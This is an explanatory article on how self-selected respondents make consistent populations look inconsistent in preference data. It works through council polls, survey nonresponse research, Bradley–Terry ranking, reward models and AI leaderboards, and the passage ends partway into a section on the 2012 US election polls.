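# Self-selected raters and false inconsistency in preference data

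## What looks inconsistent, and who was asked

Preference data record what people like or approve of, through choices between two items, ratings, votes or comments. Polling firms, shops, online forums and AI companies all collect them, and most let people choose what to respond to. People often choose based on the topic, so when an analyst pools the answers, the group can seem to contradict itself, change its mind, or prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though every member is consistent.

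A member of a town's online forum might propose closing the high street to cars and get many approving replies. A few days later, another member proposes keeping the street open and adding parking, and also gets many approving replies. Cyclists and parents of small children replied to the first proposal, while shopkeepers and people who drive in from the villages replied to the second. Nobody replied to both, because each group skipped the proposal it disliked. Someone who read both threads without checking the names might think the town can't make up its mind.

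### Reading a crowd as one person

In *DANGIT*, an essay on social media, the software developer Glyph describes how people scrolling a feed see a few posts by strangers who have never met and mistakenly conclude that "Twitter thinks" one thing or "the Internet" wants another. Anyone who argues with such a composite will find it hypocritical, but, as Glyph writes, "to be self-contradictory, one needs to have a self." The same applies to taste. If a feed shows stark Scandinavian rooms one week and rococo ones the next, minimalists most likely posted first and rococo enthusiasts later. Glyph does not attribute this to ranking algorithms, because a strictly chronological feed would also put unrelated people's posts side by side.

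The error is popularly called the Goomba fallacy. Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, repeats a Tumblr user's guess that at least 80 per cent of posts complaining that "people" say one thing and do another describe two different people. Psychologists have found a related habit in how people judge organisations. In *Hypocrisy by association*, Effron, Lucas and O'Connor (2015) ran four experiments in which participants condemned an employee more harshly for the same transgression when it went against values that the employer promoted. *Intergenerational Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that people also see hypocrisy when one generation of an organisation's members promotes values that a different generation failed to follow. But an organisation has officers who can answer for it, unlike a group of people who happened to comment on the same day.

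Readers also introduce a distortion. The moderator who posts as dang on Hacker News, a technology forum, argues that people notice the posts they dislike more often and give them more weight, so supporters and opponents of the same thing each find the site biased against them. Downloading every comment would correct for that, but the data would still leave out the members who never commented, which is the gap that matters for anyone working with a complete dataset.

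### Terms

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better, such as closing a street or adding parking. Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A resident who prefers closing the street to adding parking, and adding parking to doing nothing, would then prefer closing the street to doing nothing. In a cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The street example would be a cycle if doing nothing beat closing the street.

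A cycle in preference data is a problem because it leaves no best option to pick. A cycle in one person's preferences can also cost that person money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. After three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. Many economists therefore treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, though people sometimes violate it. The entry's example is someone who compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, decides each comparison by a different colour of ball, and ends up with a cycle. So a cycle in the data doesn't prove that the wrong people answered.

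The respondent pool is the people who answered a given question or comparison. On Monday, the pool was the cyclists and parents who commented. Response propensity is the probability that a given person answers a given question. A cyclist might have a 60% chance of commenting on a street closure but a 2% chance of commenting on a parking scheme. Such gaps arise partly because people feel more strongly about some topics than others. When a Hacker News user complained that arguments about AI had grown nastier than old ones about the programming language TypeScript, dang replied that more people feel more intensely about AI.

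Topic-dependent selection means that response propensities vary with the topic, and do so differently for different kinds of people. If everyone were half as likely to comment on parking as on closure, the parking thread would be shorter, but its mix of opinion would stay the same on average. Spurious inconsistency is inconsistency in pooled answers that would vanish if the same population answered every question. The forum's two rounds of applause are an example. If every resident had voted on both plans and supported only one of them, the two plans could not both have won a majority.

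### Four forms of apparent inconsistency

Cycles among options are the form with the longest history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the standard example, which Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. One third of a group ranks three options x, y, z; another third ranks them y, z, x; the last third ranks them z, x, y. Two thirds then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. Everyone voted on every pair and had a transitive ranking, so the cycle is genuine and higher turnout would not remove it.

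In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue from results of this kind that a group decision is only what an agreed rule produces from separate choices. They conclude that nobody should expect group decisions to show the order of a single rational mind. Topic-dependent selection can also produce a cycle, because a different pool of raters judges each pair. A Condorcet cycle reflects a real division of opinion that somebody has to settle, whereas a spurious cycle caused by selection calls for better data.

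The forum produced contradictory answers to related questions. Opinion polls can do the same when one question shows a majority for lower taxes and another shows a majority for more public spending. The poll respondents may be confused, the wording of the two questions may differ, or one person may sincerely want both and expect the money to come from somewhere else. An analyst who has only the two totals cannot tell which explanation is right.

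A change in ratings over time looks like a change of mind. If a product's average rating falls from 4.6 stars to 3.9 over a few months, buyers may have tired of it, or devoted fans may have bought it first and ordinary customers later. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that preferences do shift with experience, and that judging many examples in a row may itself change an annotator's preferences.

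Rankings can also reverse between topics. Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers from AI models, publishes separate rankings for general use, coding and other tasks. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rankings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the general table in the first week of September 2026 with 1,507 points, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 was one point ahead of Fable 5 in the coding table. Gaps that small fall within the margin of error, so this reversal may be noise. A larger reversal could mean that one model writes better code, or that people who bring coding questions want something different from an answer than other visitors do. A reversal is an inconsistency only if the same ranking was expected to hold for every topic.

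### Where people can decline to answer

Every common way of gathering preference data has points at which a person can drop out, and some have several.

| Method | What the person records | Where the person can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Answers to fixed questions | At the invitation, part-way through, or at a single question |
| Review | A star rating, often with text | Before buying or visiting, and again before writing |
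| Paid annotation | A choice between two AI answers, or a score | When taking the job, and at single items if the rules allow skipping |
| Public vote on AI answers | The better of two answers, or a tie | By staying away, by never raising a topic, or by leaving before the vote |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | At every answer, by ignoring the buttons |
| Comments | Free text | At every post, by reading on |

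Paid annotation leaves the least room for self-selection. Lambert writes that an AI developer usually buys comparisons from a data vendor, agrees on detailed written instructions with it, and receives the results in weekly batches. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. The annotator reads two answers to the same question and marks a scale, which might have five points running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale with no tie. Selection can still depend on the topic, because a vendor may deliberately send coding questions to programmers and medical questions to nurses, often for good reason. The buyer may select as well, since Lambert expects developers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality.

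On Arena the visitor has far more freedom. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, describes the procedure. A visitor types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and votes for the better one. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that reputations don't sway it. These precautions stop a visitor from voting for a favourite company and a company from choosing its opponents' questions. They don't affect who comes to the site, or which visitors ask about tax law and which about Python, since visitors choose their own topics. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, described the voters as "a large community of model enthusiasts".

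Thumbs and comments are even less controlled, because users choose which answers to rate. When someone rates one answer in fifty, the company rarely learns what they thought of the other forty-nine.

### What depends on the data

Rankings built on these votes matter commercially. Constantin (2026) reported in June 2026, in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, that every major AI laboratory used the site and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. While it was called LMArena, the company told visitors that their votes influence how developers train models and which models they release. In the September table that 凤凰网 reported, the ten leading models were within about 15 points of one another. On the scale used for chess ratings, a 15-point lead corresponds to winning about 52 per cent of contests. A change in the mix of voters that raised a model's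 share of wins by two percentage points could therefore move it from tenth place to first.

Preference data are also used as a measure of public values. A council may read its consultation responses as the will of the town, or an AI developer may ask the public how a model should behave. Lambert lists some questions that remain open even for the data that developers pay for: who the annotators are, how many people are needed to represent a population, and whether disagreement among annotators is noise or information.

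Much of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which gives each item a single score and derives the chance that it wins a comparison from the difference in scores. If A has score a and B has score b, A wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give each item a 50 per cent chance, a lead of one point gives the leader 73 per cent, and a lead of two gives 88. (Arena uses a larger scale, so its scores run into the thousands.) An analyst fits the model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the free software behind the site's rankings, does this in a few lines of code. Because each item has one score, if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C, so no set of scores can reproduce a cycle. If the model were fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair from Condorcet's three groups, it would give x,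 y and z the same score and predict a 50 per cent chance for each item in every contest, even though the votes split two to one.

A reward model applies the formula to text. In the usual design, which Lambert describes, a developer adds a small final layer to a language model so that it turns a question and an answer into one number. Training then adjusts the network so that the answer the annotator chose scores higher than the one the annotator rejected. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by one point, and close to zero when it leads by a lot. The finished reward model then replaces the annotators. It scores answers written by the language model that the developer wants to improve, and further training makes high-scoring answers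 more likely. The formula includes the question and the two answers but not the person who compared them, so a developer who trains on programmers' verdicts about code and novelists' verdicts about fiction treats them all as if one person had given them.

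## How consistent people produce a cycle

A town council wants to know what residents think of three plans for the high street: close it to cars all week (A), close it at weekends only (B), or leave it open (C). It runs three online polls, A against B, B against C, and A against C, and residents answer whichever they like. The result of each poll depends on how many residents hold each opinion and how likely those residents are to answer that poll.

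To work out the result, sort the residents into types. Each type has a share of the population (w), a response propensity for the poll in question (r), and a chance that one of its members prefers A to B (p). Then

observed share for A over B = sum of (w × r × p) ÷ sum of (w × r)

where both sums run over all the types. The sum on the right is the share of the town that answers the poll, and the sum on the left is the share that answers it and votes for A. If every type has the same propensity, r cancels and the observed share equals the true one. Otherwise, a type that answers twice as readily as another counts for twice as much per head. The population shares stay the same from poll to poll but the propensities need not, so three polls of one town can amount to polls of three different towns.

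### Two opinions and three polls

Sixty per cent of the residents rank the plans A, B, C. The other 40 per cent, many of them shopkeepers, rank them C, B, A. Everyone votes according to their ranking. If everyone answers every poll, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60 per cent of the votes.

Suppose instead that a fifth of each group answers the A–B and B–C polls. The A–C poll sets full closure against no closure at all, and it draws 30 per cent of the C-first residents but only 10 per cent of the A-first residents. In a town of 1,000 adults, the votes come out like this:

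| Poll | Votes from the 600 A-first residents | Votes from the 400 C-first residents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 120 for A | 80 for B | A wins with 60% |
| B or C | 120 for B | 80 for C | B wins with 60% |
| A or C | 60 for A | 120 for C | C wins with 67% |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although nobody in the town has a circular preference or changed their mind between polls. The problem can't be seen from turnout, which was similar across the polls at 200, 200 and 180 votes. An analyst who knew the response rates could divide each group's votes by its rate to recover the group sizes of 600 and 400, but the council sees only the totals. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes from each poll would rank C first, though most of the town ranks it last.

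A town with a real cycle could also produce these totals. Suppose five people rank the plans A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, four rank them C, A, B, and two rank them C, B, A. If all fifteen vote in all three polls, A beats B by nine votes to six, B beats C by nine to six, and C beats A by ten to five, which gives the same 60, 60 and 67 per cent. The council's figures therefore satisfy the triangle inequality, which any fixed population of transitive people must obey, and nobody can tell from the percentages alone that the cycle is spurious.

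C wins the A–C poll whenever the C-first residents, who make up 40 per cent, respond at more than 1.5 times the rate of the A-first residents, who make up 60 per cent. Response rates of 16 and 10 per cent are enough, and so are rates of 1.6 and 1 per cent. In general, the minority wins once the ratio of its response rate to the majority's exceeds the ratio of majority to minority, so a smaller gap is enough when opinion is more evenly divided. A 55–45 majority loses at a response ratio of 1.23 and a 51–49 majority at 1.05, while a 75–25 majority loses only if the ratio exceeds 3.

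Selection can also distort these polls without producing a cycle, so finding no cycles in preference data does not rule it out. In each poll the ratio may be above or below 1.5, which makes eight combinations. One gives the true ranking and two give cycles. In another, the C-first residents turn out heavily for all three polls, and the town appears to rank the plans C, B, A. The remaining four give rankings that no resident holds. For instance, if the heavy C-first turnout comes only in the A–B poll, the town appears to rank the plans B, A, C.

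Response rates can differ even when nobody declines a question. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero et al., 2026) analyses a questionnaire that asks each voter to compare two items and then compare the winner with a third. To save questions, an analyst might infer the missing comparison by transitivity where the answers allow it. In the paper's example, half the voters rank the items a, c, b and half rank them b, c, a, so exactly half prefer c to a. Voters whose favourite is a reveal that they prefer a to c in every question order. Voters whose favourite is b reveal their view of a and c only when those two items come first, as they do in two of the six possible orders. The recorded share preferring c to a is therefore (½ × 2/6) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 2/6), or one quarter.

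Shuffling the order of the items doesn't correct this, because the difference is between voters. By symmetry, c also appears to lose to b by three to one, so it comes out clearly last even though it truly ties with both of the others.

### Why two rankings alone cannot cycle

Suppose everyone in a population holds one of two strict rankings, one group is larger than the other, and everyone answers every question without error. If the groups agree about a pair of items, the item they both prefer wins every vote, and if they disagree, the larger group outvotes the smaller one. Either way, the item that the larger group ranks higher wins. The pairwise results therefore reproduce the larger group's ranking, which contains no cycle because it is strict.

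Selection breaks this proof because the larger group in the population may not be the larger group among those who answer. A poll's result depends on w × r, and the group with the larger product can change from pair to pair. In the council's polls, the A-first residents had the larger product on A–B and B–C, and the C-first residents had it on A–C.

The two rankings in that example are exact opposites, which economists call an antagonistic pair. *Conditions for Social Preference Transitivity When Cycle Involved and A Ô-Î Framework* (2022) credits the term to Inada in 1964. Rankings that aren't opposites can also produce a cycle. If the majority ranks the plans A, B, C, any minority ranking that puts C above A can produce one, such as B, C, A. A minority that only swaps A and B cannot produce a cycle at any response rate, because everyone still ranks both above C.

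The proof also assumes that people answer without error. If some of them sometimes answer against their own ranking, two rankings can produce a cycle even with full participation. Suppose 40 per cent of people always vote according to the ranking A, B, C. The other 60 per cent lean towards C, B, A, with neighbouring options one point apart on the Bradley–Terry scale, so they choose C over B and B over A 73 per cent of the time each, and C over A 88 per cent of the time. Then A beats B and B beats C with 56 per cent each, but C beats A with 53 per cent. The majority's preference wins between A and C, where its members err least often, but they err often enough in the two closer comparisons for the minority's preference to win.

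*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes a similar explanation for cycles in the choices of AI models. Seven language models chose repeatedly between pairs of items, some of which came from moral dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one person or another. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

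In nearly every combination of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to be random error around a single ranking, and a mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Each ranking's weight in that mixture is the same for every pair, so selection plays no part. An analyst who finds a cycle in data from two camps therefore can't attribute it to selection without first checking how reliably people answer.

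### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet's example of three equal groups showed that three rankings can produce a cycle without selection or error. Larson, Matteo and Shelah (2010), in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible with Possible Abstaining*, restate McGarvey's 1953 theorem that for any pattern of pairwise winners, some population of people with strict rankings will produce it by majority vote. McGarvey's construction uses n(n − 1) voters for n items, so 90 people can produce any pattern among ten items.

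Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem either. Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, review proofs that, with three or more items, some set of rankings produces a cycle under any rule that respects unanimous preferences, decides each pair only by how people rank that pair, and gives no single person control of the outcome. Arrow's impossibility theorem follows from this.

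A pool of respondents can also have a Condorcet cycle that the population lacks. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three plans in the order A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 20 per cent rank them C, A, B. With full participation, A beats both other plans. Now suppose the first group answers every poll at half the rate of everyone else. It then makes up 43 per cent of the respondents, and the other two groups 29 per cent each. A beats B with 71 per cent, B beats C with 71 per cent, and C beats A with 57 per cent. The cycle appears whenever the first group's response rate is below two thirds of everyone else's.

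When all three polls have the same mix of respondents, the topic doesn't cause the cycle. Putting all three questions to one fixed panel of these respondents would not remove the cycle, because the panel's majority preferences really are cyclic. Only answers from the missing people would remove it. If respondents hold only two rankings between them, polls with the same mix can't produce a cycle, because the majority always follows the larger group's ranking.

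### Swings and contradictions

The same formula applies when the question stays fixed and the date changes. Suppose voters split evenly between two candidates, and 10 per cent of each side answers a weekly telephone poll. After one candidate has a bad week, only 8.2 per cent of that candidate's supporters answer, while the other candidate's supporters still answer at 10 per cent. The first candidate's share in the poll falls from 50 to 45 per cent, which opens a ten-point gap. YouGov's *Beware the phantom swings* (2016) explains that a pollster who interviews different people each week can't distinguish this from 5 per cent of the electorate changing sides.

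In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues used data on the same individuals over time and found that campaign events in the 2012 US presidential race changed the make-up of daily samples more than they changed vote intentions.

The same formula works for average star ratings if p is replaced with the average rating that each type gives. Suppose devoted fans of a product give it 4.8 stars on average and other buyers give it 3.6. If five out of six early reviewers are fans, the product averages 4.6 stars. Once fans make up only a quarter of reviewers, the average falls to 3.9, even though neither group has changed its opinion.

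Selection can also make the answers to two related questions contradict each other. Suppose half of a population wants lower taxes and less public spending, while the other half wants more spending and accepts the taxes that pay for it. Of the people who want lower taxes, 30 per cent answer the tax question and 10 per cent answer the spending question. For the people who want more spending, the rates are reversed. The survey then shows 75 per cent in favour of lower taxes and 75 per cent in favour of more spending.

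If the same people had answered both questions, at least half of them would have to want both things, because two groups that each contain 75 per cent of a pool must share at least 50 per cent of it. An analyst who made that calculation would report that at least half the public wants services without paying for them, although nobody in this population does.

### Why more respondents do not help

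Survey statisticians write the effect of selection in a form that doesn't require sorting people into types. Give each person a response propensity r and an answer y, which is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 if not. The true share preferring A is the mean of y. Among those who respond, each person counts in proportion to r, so the expected share is, to a close approximation in a large population, the mean of r × y divided by the mean of r. Subtracting the true share gives the bias:

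bias = mean of (r × y) ÷ mean of r − mean of y

= [mean of (r × y) − mean of r × mean of y] ÷ mean of r

= covariance of r and y ÷ mean of r

The covariance is positive if people who prefer A are more likely than others to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if response and preference are unrelated. In the council's A–C poll, the mean propensity is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the mean of r × y is 0.06. The covariance is 0.06 − 0.18 × 0.6 = −0.048. Dividing by 0.18 gives a bias of −27 percentage points, so the poll shows 33 per cent for A when the true share is 60 per cent.

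Groves and Couper's *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* begins with a simpler case, where each person either always responds or never does. The bias is then the share of people who don't respond multiplied by the difference between the averages of respondents and nonrespondents. In one example, respondents spend an average of $201 on clothing in a quarter. If 5 per cent of people don't respond and they spend an average of $501, the survey average is $15 too low. If 40 per cent don't respond but they spend an average of $228, it is only $10.80 too low. A survey with a higher response rate can therefore have a larger bias.

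The number of people invited doesn't appear in the covariance formula, so if the council polled a town a hundred times larger with the same propensities, C would still win 67 per cent of the votes against A. Reminders that doubled everyone's propensity would double both the covariance and the mean, so the bias would not change. Reminders help only if they bring the ratio of the two groups' response rates closer to one. Adding 30 percentage points to both rates would bring them to 40 and 60 per cent, and the poll would end in a tie, still 10 points from the true result.

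Extra votes shrink the margin of error. With 180 votes, the usual 95 per cent interval for C's share runs from about 60 to 74 per cent. With 18,000 votes, it runs from about 66 to 67 per cent. C's true share is 40 per cent, so the larger poll is just as wrong but looks far more certain.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He derives an exact version of the formula by using the record of who actually answered in place of propensities. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no record is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the population that answered. Dividing by f gives

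error = correlation between answering and opinion × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation of opinion

If the council's A–C poll drew exactly the 180 votes in the example, the correlation would be about −0.26. Correlations in national polls are far smaller, but a far smaller fraction of the population answers, which makes the middle term large. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large US election survey in 2016 and voting for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400.

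Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the calculation for the 60,000 respondents of a 2024 US election study, without the study's post-election weights. The 4,222 responses from Texas predicted Trump's vote share about as well as a random sample of 19 people would have, and the 88 from Wyoming about as well as a random sample of 17. These figures include adults who didn't vote, but the errors among confirmed voters were nearly as large.

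Meng's formula assumes that people report their opinions accurately. *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects to applying it to surveys on COVID-19 vaccination for this reason. If some respondents misreport, the estimated correlation mixes their errors with the effect of selection and becomes hard to interpret. The covariance form has the same limit because it describes only the error caused by who answers.

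### When selection does no harm

Selection causes no bias on average if people's propensity to respond is unrelated to their answers. Retired people may answer far more of the council's polls than people with jobs without biasing the results, if the two groups hold the same views about the high street. This condition must hold for each question separately. Age might be unrelated to views about the street but closely related to views about pensions, so the same pool of respondents can give unbiased results on the first question and badly biased results on the second.

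Some patterns of abstention can't produce a cycle either. Larson and colleagues consider voters who each favour some of the items and vote on a pair only if they favour exactly one of the two. Since people who favour both A and B or neither abstain, A beats B exactly when more people favour A than favour B. The results therefore rank the items by their number of supporters, possibly with ties, so there can be no cycle. In the council example, by contrast, people have a preference on every pair, and their reasons for staying away vary from poll to poll.

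A bias that is the same on every question changes the vote shares but does not create a cycle, at least where people hold only two strict rankings. If the C-first residents answered all three polls at 1.2 times the rate of the A-first residents, the majority's share would drop from 60 to 56 per cent in each poll, and the ranking would stay the same. At three times the rate, the share would drop to 33 per cent, and the council would see a consistent ranking that was the reverse of the true one.

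Comparisons over time can also be accurate despite a constant bias, because subtracting one figure from another cancels it. This point came up in a dispute over very large US surveys during the pandemic. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that two of them overstated vaccination by double digits. *Big data, big problems* replies that the correlation in Meng's formula doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) accepts that such surveys can badly misjudge overall vaccination rates, but similarly argues that they may still reveal relative patterns if used appropriately.

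The cancellation depends on the bias staying constant, and Groves and Couper show how easily the bias can vary. Suppose a survey compares employment in two groups of people on welfare. In both groups, nonrespondents are 20 percentage points less likely to have a job than respondents. In the first group, 5 per cent don't respond, and 50 per cent of respondents have jobs. In the second, 50 per cent don't respond, and 30 per cent of respondents have jobs. The survey shows a gap of 20 points, but the true employment rates are 49 and 20 per cent, a gap of 29 points.

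## Surveys and polls: when the topic decides who answers

The response rates in the council's polls were invented, but survey researchers have measured real ones, some in experiments where the invitations differed only in the topic they announced. Election polls provide another kind of evidence, because pollsters ask new people the same question every week while the news changes who feels like answering.

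### Why people agree to answer

Lack of interest was the top reason people gave for refusing two large US health surveys, one in 1978 and one in 2008, according to the US National Research Council's 2013 review, *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys*. That answer could mean they were uninterested in the topic or in surveys generally. In 2000, the survey methodologist Robert Groves and two colleagues introduced leverage-salience theory, which attempts to separate such reasons.

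A survey request has several features, such as its topic, sponsor, length and payment. A feature's leverage is how strongly it pulls a given person towards taking part or pushes them away. Its salience is how prominent it is in the request. A feature's influence depends on both, and a person agrees if the combined influence of all the features favours taking part.

Suppose the council posts a twenty-minute questionnaire about parking and prints the topic and the length on the envelope. For a shopkeeper, the topic is worth +3 and the length −2, so the total is positive and she fills it in. Her neighbour has no car and no view on parking, so the topic is worth 0 to him. His total is −2, and he throws the envelope away. If the council enclosed a banknote worth +3 to each of them, he would fill in the questionnaire too, and her decision would not change. With no money enclosed and no topic on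 the envelope, she would also throw it away.

The theory therefore predicts that people will be more willing to take surveys on topics that interest them, and that money will narrow the gap between interested and uninterested people. It also predicts bias in the answers to questions about the topic, because the people who refused for lack of interest would have answered those questions differently.

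The announced topic affects who fills out the questionnaire as a whole. Everyone who returns the council's form could answer every question on it, so the answers to any two of its questions come from nearly the same people. Different people may have responded to a form that the council announced under another topic or sent out in another month, which is a problem when an analyst compares the two forms.

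### Experiments with the topic

Groves, Presser and Dipko (2004), in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions*, tested all three predictions. They combined five survey topics with samples from five populations whose known attributes were related to those topics, and varied the incentive. Among people who heard the survey introduction, the odds of cooperating were roughly 40 per cent higher when the topic was likely to interest them.

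Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so a 40 per cent increase in the odds raises a cooperation rate of 50 per cent to 58 per cent, or a rate of 10 per cent to 13.5 per cent. Groves, Presser and Dipko suspected that the gap would have been much larger if the introduction had given the topic more prominence. The effect on the final response rate was smaller because, whatever the topic, some people were never at home, were too ill to take part or didn't speak the right language.

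A gap of this size could reverse the result of a close poll if only one side found the topic interesting. If half of the uninterested people respond, the interested respond at 1.17 times their rate, which is enough for a minority of 47 per cent to outnumber the majority among respondents. If only a tenth of the uninterested respond, the ratio is 1.35, and a minority of 43 per cent would appear to win. The same difference in odds therefore biases the result more when response rates are low. But people on both sides of an issue are often interested in it. If committed supporters and committed opponents of a road closure are equally keen to answer, the poll exaggerates how strongly people feel but may still show the right winner.

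The evidence that money narrows the gap is weaker. *Beyond Response Rates* (Medway, 2012), a dissertation on survey incentives, found only mixed support for this effect in the experiments that Groves and his colleagues published in 2004 and 2006. The other studies Medway reviews have conflicting results. In a follow-up to a survey in Detroit, enclosing five dollars raised the response rate more among people with little involvement in their community than among the more involved. In another experiment, five dollars brought more people who did no volunteer work into a postal survey but not into an equivalent telephone survey. When interviewers for the US National Cancer Institute promised cash for taking part in a health survey, the share of respondents who had had cancer went up, although one would expect them to answer without being paid.

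In 2006, Groves and his colleagues tried to produce topic-related bias by varying the apparent topic of a survey. Only one of their several experiments showed a significant effect of the topic, according to Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error*. In that experiment, the researchers mailed questionnaires to members of the American Birding Association, contributors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the general public. Some received a questionnaire entitled "Birds, Bird-Watching, and Birding", and others one about the design of indoor shopping malls.

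The birders returned the bird questionnaire at much higher rates than the other two groups. Among the wildlife contributors, those who returned the bird questionnaire were much more likely to say they had watched birds in the past year than those who returned the mall questionnaire. Including two dollars in the envelope weakened this link.

The wildlife contributors are an example of false inconsistency, since one population appeared to have different habits depending on the questionnaire's title. But selection may not explain all of the difference. The bird questionnaire had a large picture of a bird on its cover, and Tourangeau and colleagues suspect that the picture also reminded people of bird-watching they would otherwise have forgotten to report.

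The researchers designed their own experiment to tell the two effects apart. In January 2007, 3,000 members of two volunteer web panels completed a general survey that included questions about guns and crime. In March, the researchers invited all 3,000 to a seemingly unrelated survey and randomly varied its stated topic, sponsor and length. Because they already had everyone's January answers, they could compare the people who came back with those who didn't.

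The topic made almost no difference. When the invitation mentioned crime prevention, 67.8 per cent completed the survey, compared with 67.0 per cent when it mentioned gun control policies. People who had rated the topic as important in January were no more likely to take part. Varying the fictitious sponsor (a coalition of gun owners, a coalition for victims of gun violence or a neutral research centre) made no clear difference either. Expected length mattered a little, since 69.9 per cent completed the survey when they expected it to take five minutes and 65.4 per cent when they expected twenty.

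The labels did affect people's answers. Respondents expressed slightly more support for gun control when the stated topic was crime prevention than when it was gun control. When the survey named one of the two campaigning sponsors, people who had leaned towards or against gun control in January seemed to move further in the same direction, though the evidence was statistically marginal. Two surveys with different labels can therefore produce conflicting results even if the same people answer both, and reweighting the respondents will not fix that.

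Nearly everyone in this experiment had experience taking surveys. Only 4 per cent of the people invited from one panel and 15 per cent from the other had completed the January survey. Belonging to five or more web panels strongly predicted taking part in March, but interest in the topic did not predict participation. People who join panels for points and prizes may not care what a survey is about.

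Other web surveys have shown that the topic affects response. *Compensating for low topic interest and long surveys*, by Marcus, Bosnjak and Lindner, reports a field experiment in which surveys on highly salient topics drew considerably more responses. Offering people personalised feedback on their answers made up for a dull topic.

Naming the topic can also put people off. *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics* describes a 2022 experiment in which McGregor and colleagues got a higher response rate by not telling people that a survey was about politics. This result fits the theory if politics repels more people than it attracts, but a higher response rate doesn't show that the answers became more representative. *Personality traits, panel tenure, survey topic, and context*, an analysis of two long-running online studies, notes that researchers have examined the role of topic interest mainly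 in one-off surveys. Less is known about its role when the same people repeatedly decide whether to take part.

### Why the response rate is a poor guide

In 2008, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 studies that measured nonresponse bias. The National Research Council reports that they found very little correlation between the share of people who didn't respond and the size of the bias. Bias also depends on how much the people who didn't respond differ from those who did on each question, so the survey about birds could badly overstate bird-watching and still give an accurate figure for left-handedness.

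The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared its usual five-day telephone poll, which had a response rate of 25 per cent, with a slower and more rigorous version that reached 50 per cent. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other seven. This is only partly reassuring about the usual poll, because the rigorous one also missed half of its sample, and both could have missed the same kinds of people.

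Even a survey with a fairly high response rate can have a large error. A Belgian health survey with a 61 per cent response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19 per cent lower than the figure from the national census, which 96.5 per cent of people answered.

Selection can make surveys contradict each other and can also hide a trend, as research on volunteering shows. Estimates of how many Americans volunteer varied greatly from survey to survey, and they didn't fall over the years as other measures of community life did. In a 2009 study, Abraham and colleagues followed people from a large government survey that asked about volunteering into a later survey on how Americans use their time. Volunteers were more likely than others to answer the later survey. Surveys with low response rates therefore tend to include too many volunteers. As response rates fell over the years, this excess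 probably grew and made volunteering look steadier than it was.

The usual remedy is to weight respondents so that their ages, sexes and education levels match the population's. That worked for a US survey on adult education in which women responded more often than men. It doesn't work for surveys about volunteering, because volunteers respond more often than non-volunteers within each demographic group. If young men are given more weight, for example, volunteers are still overrepresented among them.

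Another remedy is to recruit people who would otherwise not respond. Medway describes an experiment in which a prepaid five-dollar incentive brought more nonvoters into a survey about elections and reduced the bias in reported voting by about six percentage points, although the reduction was not statistically significant. Across the studies that Groves and Peytcheva compiled, incentives had no significant effect on the size of the bias, but few of those studies used incentives.

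### The 2012 debate and the Xbox panel

Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in mid-September 2012. Most commentators thought Obama lost their first televised debate on 3 October, and Romney led in nine of the twelve polls over the next week. Several million voters appeared to have changed their minds.

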